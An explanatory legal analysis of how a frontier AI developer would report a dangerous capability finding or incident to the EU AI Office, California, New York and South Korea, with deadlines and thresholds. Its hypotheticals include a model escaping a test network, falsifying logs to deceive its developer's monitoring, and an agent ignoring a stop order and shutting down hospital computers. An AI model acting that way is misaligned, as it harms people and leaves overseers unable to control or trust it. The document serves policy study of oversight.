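# When an AI developer must report one dangerous finding to several governments

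## Why would one company report the same finding to several governments?

A company that builds advanced AI models may have to send safety reports about one model to several governments, each under a separate law. Suppose a San Francisco developer is testing a new model a few weeks before release and finds that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. The model has run only on the company's own machines, and no outsider has been harmed, but the company's lawyers still have to work out whom to tell. In December 2026, they would have to consider an office of the European Commission in Brussels, California's emergency services agency and a South Korean ministry. From 1 January 2027, they would also have to consider New York's financial regulator. Each law defines reportable events differently, so the company may have to report the finding to some of these agencies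 but not others.

### What the company has found

The laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to write, program, translate and do much else) trained with a very large amount of computing power. Lawmakers measure that power in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that computers carry out during training. California, New York and South Korea all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes that the EU's threshold for its strictest rules is 10^25, a tenth of that. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore come under the EU's strictest rules but fall below the other three thresholds.

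Counting operations is a rough way to pick out dangerous models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, pointed to a clarification that this count includes both the first and later stages of training. Another user replied that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Either way, a company could find a serious hacking ability in a model that three of the four laws do not treat as a frontier model. According to Brookings, critics of the California law also worry that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. The San Francisco model in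 this example is above 10^26 operations.

The engineers would have learned what the model can do by running tests called evaluations. To test hacking, they can build a practice network that imitates a real company's, with servers, passwords and defensive software, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and record how far it gets. They then try again with better instructions, more tools or more computing time, because a poor first result may only mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a guide to the EU's voluntary code for developers, also lists question sets, standard benchmarks, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and studies of how much the model improves what people can do. Developers test on a substitute when the real material is too dangerous to handle.

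Developers who sign the Code promise to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a given amount of training, and a full assessment before they put the model on the market. They also sort risks into tiers and leave a safety margin between a test result and the level they consider unacceptable, partly because, as noted above, a test can understate what a model can do.

The San Francisco engineers have a capability finding, meaning they have discovered that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done any harm. An incident is an event. It would be an incident if the same model got into a real company's servers, and the servers' owner would have reason to complain. A finding can give a government earlier warning, but it is harder to write into law because it rests on a judgement about a test and there may be no victim or damage. Testing can also lead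 to an incident. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, days before the EU gained the power to demand access to such models.

### The four laws

**European Union.** One part of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, and developers send their reports on these models to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. The rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for models with "systemic risk", the class marked out by the 10^25 line. Developers may show that they meet their duties by signing the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, or in some other way. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 to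 comply.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other rules, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the delay concerns high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

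The AI Office started to use its powers quickly. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Its capacity is weaker. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

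**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a portal for filing confidentially. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings estimated that it covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

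SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, but California is still working out how to run it. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats some basic matters as choices the state has yet to get right, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incoming incident information. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans amid alarm over rogue AI incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

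New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes no duties until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The final version uses California's thresholds for both computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises the state's banks and insurers, but its authority over AI developers extends well beyond finance.

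New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring. James's office will be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A lawyer advising the San Francisco company in December 2026 would therefore tell it to register in New York now and to expect reporting duties within weeks.

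South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers it and receives developers' reports on how they manage risk. The Act covers AI businesses broadly and adds safety duties for very large systems. Size alone may not put a system in that group. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters from the International Trade Administration, lists 10^26 operations alongside state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative to answer the government's inquiries if it passes any one of several thresholds, such as a million average daily users in the country.

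Korea's MSIT is holding off on most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Cooley, another law firm, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $21,000. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual turnover up to $300 million, about 14,000 times as much. MSIT can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

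### Why the duties overlap

None of these laws gives sole authority over a model to the government where its developer is headquartered. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that the EU AI Act covers providers from outside the EU if they supply AI systems to the European market. Korea's law, by Cooley's account, covers systems abroad that affect users or markets in Korea. The New York bill, as published by the State Senate, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's law applies most directly to the company in the example, which does its work there, and Brookings observes that most of the major AI companies also operate in the state. A model built in San Francisco and offered worldwide can meet all four laws' geographic tests.

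A finding made early in testing may concern fewer governments than the same finding made a week before launch. While the model is still in the laboratory, California has a clear connection to it, and New York would too if part of the team worked in Manhattan. The EU's claim depends on the company putting the model on sale there, although a developer that has signed the Code must assess the model's risks and send the AI Office a report before then. Korea's claim depends on an effect on Korean users or markets, which is hard to show for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

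Reporting a finding to another government does not satisfy New York's law, because its duties add to whatever other laws require. The DFS office may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but the law makes no such allowance for a filing in California, Brussels or Seoul. A developer could avoid the EU or Korean rules by staying out of those markets, but it would lose the revenue from them. The number of governments requiring reports may also rise. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law with its own incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

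The four recipients do not represent four countries, however. International law treats California and New York as parts of one country, the United States, and the federal government represents both abroad. None of the four offices belongs to that government. The AI Office acts for a union of 27 countries, and a report to it is not a report to the French or German government. No treaty obliges one government to warn another of a finding like the one in San Francisco. What a government knows about it therefore depends on its own reporting law, on what the company volunteers, or on another government's willingness to share.

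## Which findings must be reported, and to whom?

None of the four laws has a stand-alone duty to report a dangerous ability that a developer finds in its own model. Each law has triggers, the legal conditions that make a report compulsory, and the trigger for an incident report is almost always harm that has already happened. The San Francisco company's model can break into defended networks but has not harmed anyone, so little in the incident rules would apply. The company's lawyers would look instead to the other documents it must file, such as the risk report sent to Brussels around a launch or the summaries sent to California every few months.

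### The EU's serious incidents

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

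- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption in the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet the definition. The word "indirectly" widens it to include harm that happens through someone else's actions, as when a chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse gives it to a patient. The item on fundamental rights could cover a recruitment tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants. But the definition lists only outcomes, so it doesn't cover a model that could shut down a power grid but hasn't done so.

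The two articles also don't quite match, because Article 3(49) concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, while Article 55 puts the duty on the company that makes the underlying model. If something goes wrong while a hospital or bank is running the system, the model's developer may not hear about it unless the customer complains.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act until the provider places the model on the market. This exemption clearly covers the San Francisco engineers while they run their practice network. It does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which Article 3(57) defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An AI agent that gets out of a practice network by accident hardly fits that definition, so a developer could argue that the exemption still covers the escape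 because it happened during testing. A regulator could answer that breaking into a stranger's server is not testing, whatever the engineers were doing when the break-in began. The wording supports either argument. The exemption ends when the model goes on the market, so a company that discovers the hacking ability after that cannot rely on it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to report a wider set of events. The Code's reporting timetable covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) or a model copying out its own weights. Article 3(49) does not mention weights. On its face, the Code would have a signatory report such a theft even if it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition.

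The Code also covers near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. A developer does not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss, but it may have to revisit its risk assessment and update what it has told the AI Office about the model. If a serious incident follows, the developer's report should include any related pattern of near misses it has noticed. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss some time after it happened, as part of a longer document.

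The hacking result would go into the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory must submit before launch. The report covers the risks the developer looked for, the evaluations it ran, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, offensive hacking is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, so the San Francisco company would have to include the result even though nobody has been hurt.

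A finding made after launch can also reach the AI Office through the Model Report. A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think its original case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in what the model can do, whether from further training, access to new tools or more computing time when the model runs. If customers' engineers connected the model to new software in March and the model proved far better at hacking than the January tests had shown, the developer would have to send the AI Office an update.

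This arrangement leaves some findings out. A developer that abandons a model after an alarming test never places it on the market, so it owes no Model Report. A developer may also keep a model for its own staff, and Recital 97 of the Act indicates that the model duties do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Companies that have not signed the Code must still evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, but they can document that work in another form, and the AI Office may have to ask for the documents.

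### California's four categories

California's SB 53 uses a different term, critical safety incident, and a narrower list. The text that the California Legislature published as *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
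- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the category on weights would not require the company to file an incident report with Cal OES unless somebody was hurt. A signatory of the EU Code would have to report the same theft to the AI Office.

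A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government.

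The category on catastrophic risk is unclear about how much harm it requires. On a strict reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties has come about only when there are more than 50 casualties. On a looser reading, it has come about when a model helps build a chemical weapon, even if the weapon kills only three people. A cautious lawyer would probably report the smaller event, but the strict reading fits the wording at least as well.

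The deception category is the only one of California's incident categories that requires no harm, and it comes closest to covering a finding. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, so fooling a customer does not count. It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which would cover a model that edits its own activity logs, but probably not one that pretends to have finished a task. The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Finally, the manner of the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds apply here too.

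Under the condition about evaluations, a company owes no incident report if it builds a test that tempts a model to switch off its monitoring and the model does so. A company that never looks for this behaviour but comes across it while the model is fixing software for its staff does owe a report, if the other conditions hold. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because without it the companies that tested hardest would file the most reports, and some might test less. But a well-designed test can produce better evidence than a stray episode, and Cal OES will not receive that evidence as an incident.

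It is also unclear what an evaluation is "designed to elicit". The San Francisco engineers designed their test to bring out hacking. If the model falsified the logs during that test to hide its actions from them, the exclusion probably would not apply, because they had not set out to elicit deception against themselves. If they had told the model to avoid detection by any means, the company would have a better argument that the test was designed to elicit the falsification.

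The legislature described the purpose of incident reports more broadly than it defined the incidents. Its findings state that timely reports help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, yet three of the four incident categories require actual harm. During the bill's passage, legislators folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk and took models below the computing threshold out of its scope. In the Carnegie study, Ziosi and the other contributors list models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases among the past year's documented concerns. They write that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. If a model breaks into a database without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident fits no category unless it causes catastrophic damage.

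### California's other routes for a finding

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. Cal OES receives these summaries through the same portal as incident reports. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not have to send summaries.

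Internal use means that the company's own staff or automated systems run the model. Companies often use a new model for programming and research well before customers can buy it, and a model that can hack might get around the company's safeguards while doing that work. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the San Francisco company assesses what its new model could do on its internal network, the hacking result clearly belongs in that assessment, and the company sends a summary of the assessment to Cal OES.

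A finding that the model gives novices useful help with dangerous pathogens might not be reported that way, because the danger comes mainly from future customers and an assessment of internal use could reasonably treat it as minor. It would instead go into the transparency report, which a developer must publish on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must include in this report summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card, the long technical document that companies often publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

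The transparency report is public, so officials in California, Paris and Tokyo can all read it at the same time. The developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, but must describe the removals and give reasons as far as those concerns allow. Letting outside testers use the model does not count as deployment under the law, so a developer can have another organisation check a finding for months without having to publish a report.

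Employees can also report findings themselves. SB 53 forbids a developer to prevent or punish a covered employee's disclosure to the attorney general or a federal authority if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This applies even if no incident has occurred. An engineer who thought the company was concealing the hacking result could use this protection, but officials would then depend on one person's willingness to come forward.

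### New York's copy, and Illinois

New York adopted California's definitions almost unchanged. The final RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate has the same four categories of critical safety incident, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same conditions on deception. It also requires transparency reports at deployment and summaries of internal-use assessments. A company that classifies an event as a critical safety incident in California will usually classify it the same way in New York.

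*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the remaining differences between the two laws. New York's law is expressly limited to models with a link to the state, while California's has no such express limit. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities for academic research. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so it would not give the San Francisco engineer an equivalent route to New York officials. Its deadline for reporting incidents is also much shorter than California's.

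California and New York also differ in smaller ways that affect findings. In California, the developer may set a different reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries and tell Cal OES. In New York, the developer may request a different schedule, but the DFS office has to agree to it. The New York office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could try to use regulation to ask for capability findings, which the statute does not cover. California's codified section on Counsel Stack encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. The New York text has no such provision.

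Illinois's law began as a bill, SB 315. The Carnegie study describes it, like New York's, as inspired by California's SB 53, so its incident categories are likely to be similar to California's. A developer would need to check the enacted wording and start date before relying on that.

### South Korea's Article 32

South Korea's AI Basic Act has no list of reportable incidents. Under Article 32, an AI business whose system passes the computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both efforts to MSIT. The article leaves the practical detail to a ministry notice.

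As written, this covers the hacking finding more directly than the American incident rules do. The ability to break into networks is a risk the company has identified and assessed, so it belongs in the results whether or not the model has harmed anyone. An actual break-in would belong there too, because the risk-management system should have caught it. Article 32 does not distinguish between the two, and the Act does not require a separate incident report like those in Europe and California.

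The article may have applied to few systems so far, if any. A system must meet the conditions on advanced technology and broad impact as well as the computing threshold. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry held that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them all. That judgement predates the largest models of 2026, so it may no longer hold. The San Francisco company has a model above 10^26 operations, but it would still have to work out whether the model meets the other conditions before it knew whether it had any duty to MSIT.

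### Which models are large enough to count

All these duties depend on the size of the model, and the four laws do not all count computing in quite the same way. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) notes that California's figure includes adjustments made after the main training run. New York uses the same formula, which counts the original run, any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

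Adding the stages of training together can change whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and then 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make it a better programmer. Neither stage alone passes the 10^26 threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the finished product is a frontier model in both states. The rules are less clear for a model still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, but the definition of a frontier model refers to one that "was trained" with that much computing. An alarming test result at 6 × 10^25 operations may or may not count as a finding about a frontier model.

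The state laws count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, but chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster. According to a commenter on backslashN's post, the faster of two common formats is about twice as fast as the other on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on the newest. If two companies used the same chips for the same number of weeks, the one using the faster format could therefore reach 10^26 operations while the other stayed well below it.

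The EU's count is broader because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which is text or other material produced by another model. The state laws do not mention it. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations on data that took another 3 × 10^24 to generate would total 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed the EU threshold. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model does not pose that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact. Neither American state has an equivalent power to designate individual models.

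Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to what California and New York count. If it is right, most of those models are not frontier models in either state. Neither state would require a report of an incident involving one of them, even if it killed someone, though California would encourage one. Anthropic also would not have to send Cal OES internal-use summaries about those models. The company would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models, such as Mythos, passed the threshold, but these duties apply only to its frontier models. The models under 10^26 operations would also fall below South Korea's threshold.

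The EU is probably legally entitled to risk reports on many 2026 Claude models that California, New York and South Korea do not treat as large enough. A Claude model escapes the EU's presumption only if its training used no more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of 10^26. The post by backslashN quotes Anthropic as writing that "in many cases they used considerably less", but this does not establish that any used that little.

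The gap may grow as training becomes more efficient. The same commenter on backslashN's post roughly calculated that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and training methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. The state definitions cover only models trained with *more* than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with exactly that many would fall outside them, despite having the same abilities as one that was covered a few months earlier. The inputs to this calculation are guesses. The commenter had previously estimated 3 × 10^26 for an earlier group of Claude models and lowered the figure after Anthropic's statement, which also shows how hard it is for an outsider to check whether a model is covered.

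California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it has to weigh, including whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department stopped taking public comments for this first review on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's statement. The Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards, so the state may change more than the number in the definition.

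Replacing the number would not be simple. Kaplan's post discusses how laboratories could pace their own progress using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. A legal threshold based on loss alone could therefore miss a model that learned to hack mainly through reinforcement learning. The states' present formula does count that stage.

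### Three events under the four laws

Suppose the San Francisco company has signed the EU Code, has more than $500 million in revenue, and does part of its development in Manhattan. Its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the company plans to sell it in Europe and South Korea. We can then apply all four laws to three hypothetical events.

In the *hacking test*, the model breaks into the practice network a few weeks before launch, and nothing leaves the company's machines. In the *escape*, the model gets out of the practice network during another pre-launch test. It has access to the open internet for six hours before engineers stop it, but it doesn't copy its weights or damage anything. In the *hospital deaths*, the model is already on sale. An agent built on it ignores a customer's order to stop and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and three patients die. The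 New York column assumes that the RAISE Act's duties have taken effect.

| Event | European Union | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | No incident report. The finding goes in the Model Report for the launch. | No incident report. Cal OES receives a summary if the finding is part of an internal-use assessment. A public summary follows at launch. | As in California, with the internal-use summary going to the DFS office. | The finding goes in the Article 32 results, if the system meets all the conditions. |
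| Escape | Probably no incident report, because none of the listed harms has occurred. It is a near miss that the developer should weigh in the Model Report. | An incident report only if the model deceived the developer and the other deception conditions hold. Otherwise as for the hacking test. | As in California. | The Article 32 results, if the system meets all the conditions. The Act has no separate incident report. |
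| Hospital deaths | A serious incident, which the company reports to the AI Office. | A critical safety incident if the developer lost control of the model, which the company reports to Cal OES. | As in California, with the report going to the DFS office. | The Article 32 results, if the system meets all the conditions. MSIT may also investigate. |

The reporting rules overlap most on the hospital deaths, but small changes to the facts would end that overlap. If the agent had obeyed its instructions and a criminal had used it to shut down the hospital, the EU definition would still apply because three people died. In California and New York, it would be hard to call this a loss of control, and nobody accessed or changed the model's weights. That leaves the catastrophic risk category, and three deaths are too few under its strict reading. The developer would have to report the incident to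 the EU but might not have to report it to either state.

In the United States, whether the company must report the escape depends on how the model got out. If an engineer had left a connection open and the model used it, there was no deception and no incident report is due. If the model falsified a log to hide the escape from the engineers, the deception category may apply, and the company has to decide whether six hours on the internet demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and officials may never learn that it did. In Europe, the escape is not reportable because it caused no harm. If the model had copied its weights to a rented server, the Code's entry for cybersecurity breaches would apply, although the company could still claim the exemption for testing before release.

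The hacking test does not trigger an incident report in any column. Each government learns of it, if at all, from a document that the company prepares because a launch is approaching or a reporting period has ended. The launch matters most for the AI Office and for the public summaries in the two states. If the result alarmed the company so much that it cancelled the release and stopped its own staff from using the model, there would be no Model Report and no transparency report. An internal-use summary would be due only if the company had already assessed that risk. The four governments could therefore be least likely to learn of the most worrying finding.

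## When does each government hear, and how much is it told?

A developer that had to report one incident under all four laws might have to tell South Korea within a day, but would have about two weeks to tell California. Each law counts its deadline from an event it names. That event can matter as much as the length of the deadline, because a developer may need days to work out whether it has happened. The developer also learns more over time, so governments that hear at different times tend to hear different things.

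### The four clocks

Under SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, the state office that reviews these reports. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell "an authority" suited to the incident within 24 hours. That authority could be a police force and need not be Cal OES. A company could call the police on the first day and lawfully wait two more weeks before reporting to Cal OES.

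New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under the statutory wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay the deadline by delaying its determination. Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination, so the final law is stricter on this point than the deal she announced. New York also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, modelled on California's.

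In Article 55 of the AI Act, the European Union (2024) required reports "without undue delay" and gave no number of days. The Code of Practice supplies the numbers for companies that have signed it. Under its Commitment 9, the first report is due within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
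- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

These periods start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. They can start before the company has proof that the model caused the harm, because the Code also covers links the company suspects with reasonable likelihood. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. A company that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline and would have to justify its own interpretation of undue delay, probably to officials who have the Code's deadlines in mind.

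South Korea's Act has no deadline for reporting incidents, but MSIT has drafted a notice under Article 32 that would add one. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, described the draft in comments to the ministry on 24 August. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the company would report that it had occurred. Counting from that report, the company would have 7 days to report its first response and 15 days to report the outcome. BSA asked MSIT to hold the notice back until a study group had finished reviewing the Act, and the ministry may still change the deadlines, so every Korean date below is provisional.

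BSA also objected that the draft leaves the start of the 24 hours unclear. A company might first suspect an incident on Monday, reasonably believe it happened on Wednesday and confirm it the following week, and the draft doesn't specify which of these counts as awareness. BSA compared the 24 hours with California's 15 days and with the EU's deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which come from a different part of the AI Act. The Code's deadlines are a closer comparison for a general-purpose model, but BSA's complaint still holds because even the shortest of them is two days.

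### One breach with dates

Suppose an intruder gets into the San Francisco company's systems over the last weekend of February 2027 and alters the weights of a model that it sells in all four jurisdictions. A warehouse robot running on the altered model breaks a worker's arm. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March, the company discovers the breach and the injury. Its engineers have already restored the original weights, so nobody is in imminent danger. Suppose also that the incident is reportable under all four laws, that the company has signed the EU Code, and that MSIT has adopted its draft unchanged.

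The third column of the table gives the latest time the company can lawfully report if it understands everything at 09:00 that Monday. The fourth gives the latest time if the company needs ten days to determine what happened and no reporting period starts until it finishes, at 09:00 on Thursday 11 March. Hours are in San Francisco time. Where a law counts in days, the deadline is the end of the day at the recipient's office.

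| Recipient | What starts the clock | Facts clear on 1 March | Clock starts on 11 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (draft) | Awareness of the incident | 09:00, Tuesday 2 March | 09:00, Friday 12 March |
| New York | Determination, or facts giving a reasonable belief | 09:00, Thursday 4 March | 10:00, Sunday 14 March |
| European Union (Code) | Awareness that the model was involved | Saturday 6 March | Tuesday 16 March |
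| California | Discovery of the incident | Tuesday 16 March | Friday 26 March |

New York's later deadline falls at 10:00 because American clocks go forward an hour that night. The EU's Saturday deadline could move to Monday 8 March, because the EU's general rules for counting time extend a period of days that ends at a weekend to the next working day. It isn't clear that those rules apply to a voluntary code, so a careful company would file by Saturday.

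The order of recipients is the same in both columns: South Korea, New York, the EU, California. That order holds only because all four deadlines moved together, and they might not. Suppose that on 1 March the company has strong evidence that the intruder altered the model but hasn't proved it. New York's reporting period has probably started, because the evidence supports a reasonable belief, and the Code's test of reasonable likelihood is probably met too. If MSIT took "awareness" to mean confirmation, the Korean deadline would still move to 12 March. New York would then hear first, on 4 March, followed by the EU on 6 March and South Korea third.

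California's deadline also depends on when someone is hurt. If the robot had broken the worker's arm on 8 March instead, the company could not have discovered a critical safety incident before that date, and its report to Cal OES would be due on 23 March at the earliest. The Code's five-day period for reporting the breach would still have started on 1 March.

The kind of harm can change which government must be told first. If the breach had also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, the Code's two-day deadline would have fallen on 3 March, and the developer would have had to tell Brussels before New York. If a model caused a death without any breach, the EU's deadline would be ten days, a week longer than New York's.

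The governments also have different rules for follow-up reports. If the company used the whole 24 hours, it would file its first Korean report on Wednesday 3 March by Seoul's calendar. Its report on the first response would be due on 10 March and its report on the outcome on 18 March. It would have to send Brussels an update by 3 April if the incident was still open, or a final report by 10 May if it had resolved the incident on 11 March. California allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more, and New York's Act sets no date for a second report, so both states could end up with only the first report.

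### The slower timetable for a finding

If a dangerous capability has harmed nobody, governments learn of it through the summaries and risk reports described in the previous section, so when they hear depends on the company's schedule. Suppose the San Francisco company discovers on 1 March 2027 that a new model can break into defended networks, and plans to launch the model on Monday 12 April.

The European Commission would probably already know that the model existed. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. That notice concerns the model's size and needn't include any finding about hacking. The finding would come with the Model Report on 12 April. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the Code lets the company send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business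 days after launch. The full report would then be due by Monday 3 May, nine weeks after the discovery.

California and New York could hear sooner. If the company sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter and finishes its assessment in time, both states would have a summary on 31 March. If the assessment ran a week into April, they might not get the result until 30 June, 121 days after the discovery, although the company would have published its transparency report at launch. A state official could complain only that the schedule was slow, because no law sets a deadline for a company to finish assessing what it has found.

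As of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known developer large enough to be required to provide these summaries, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

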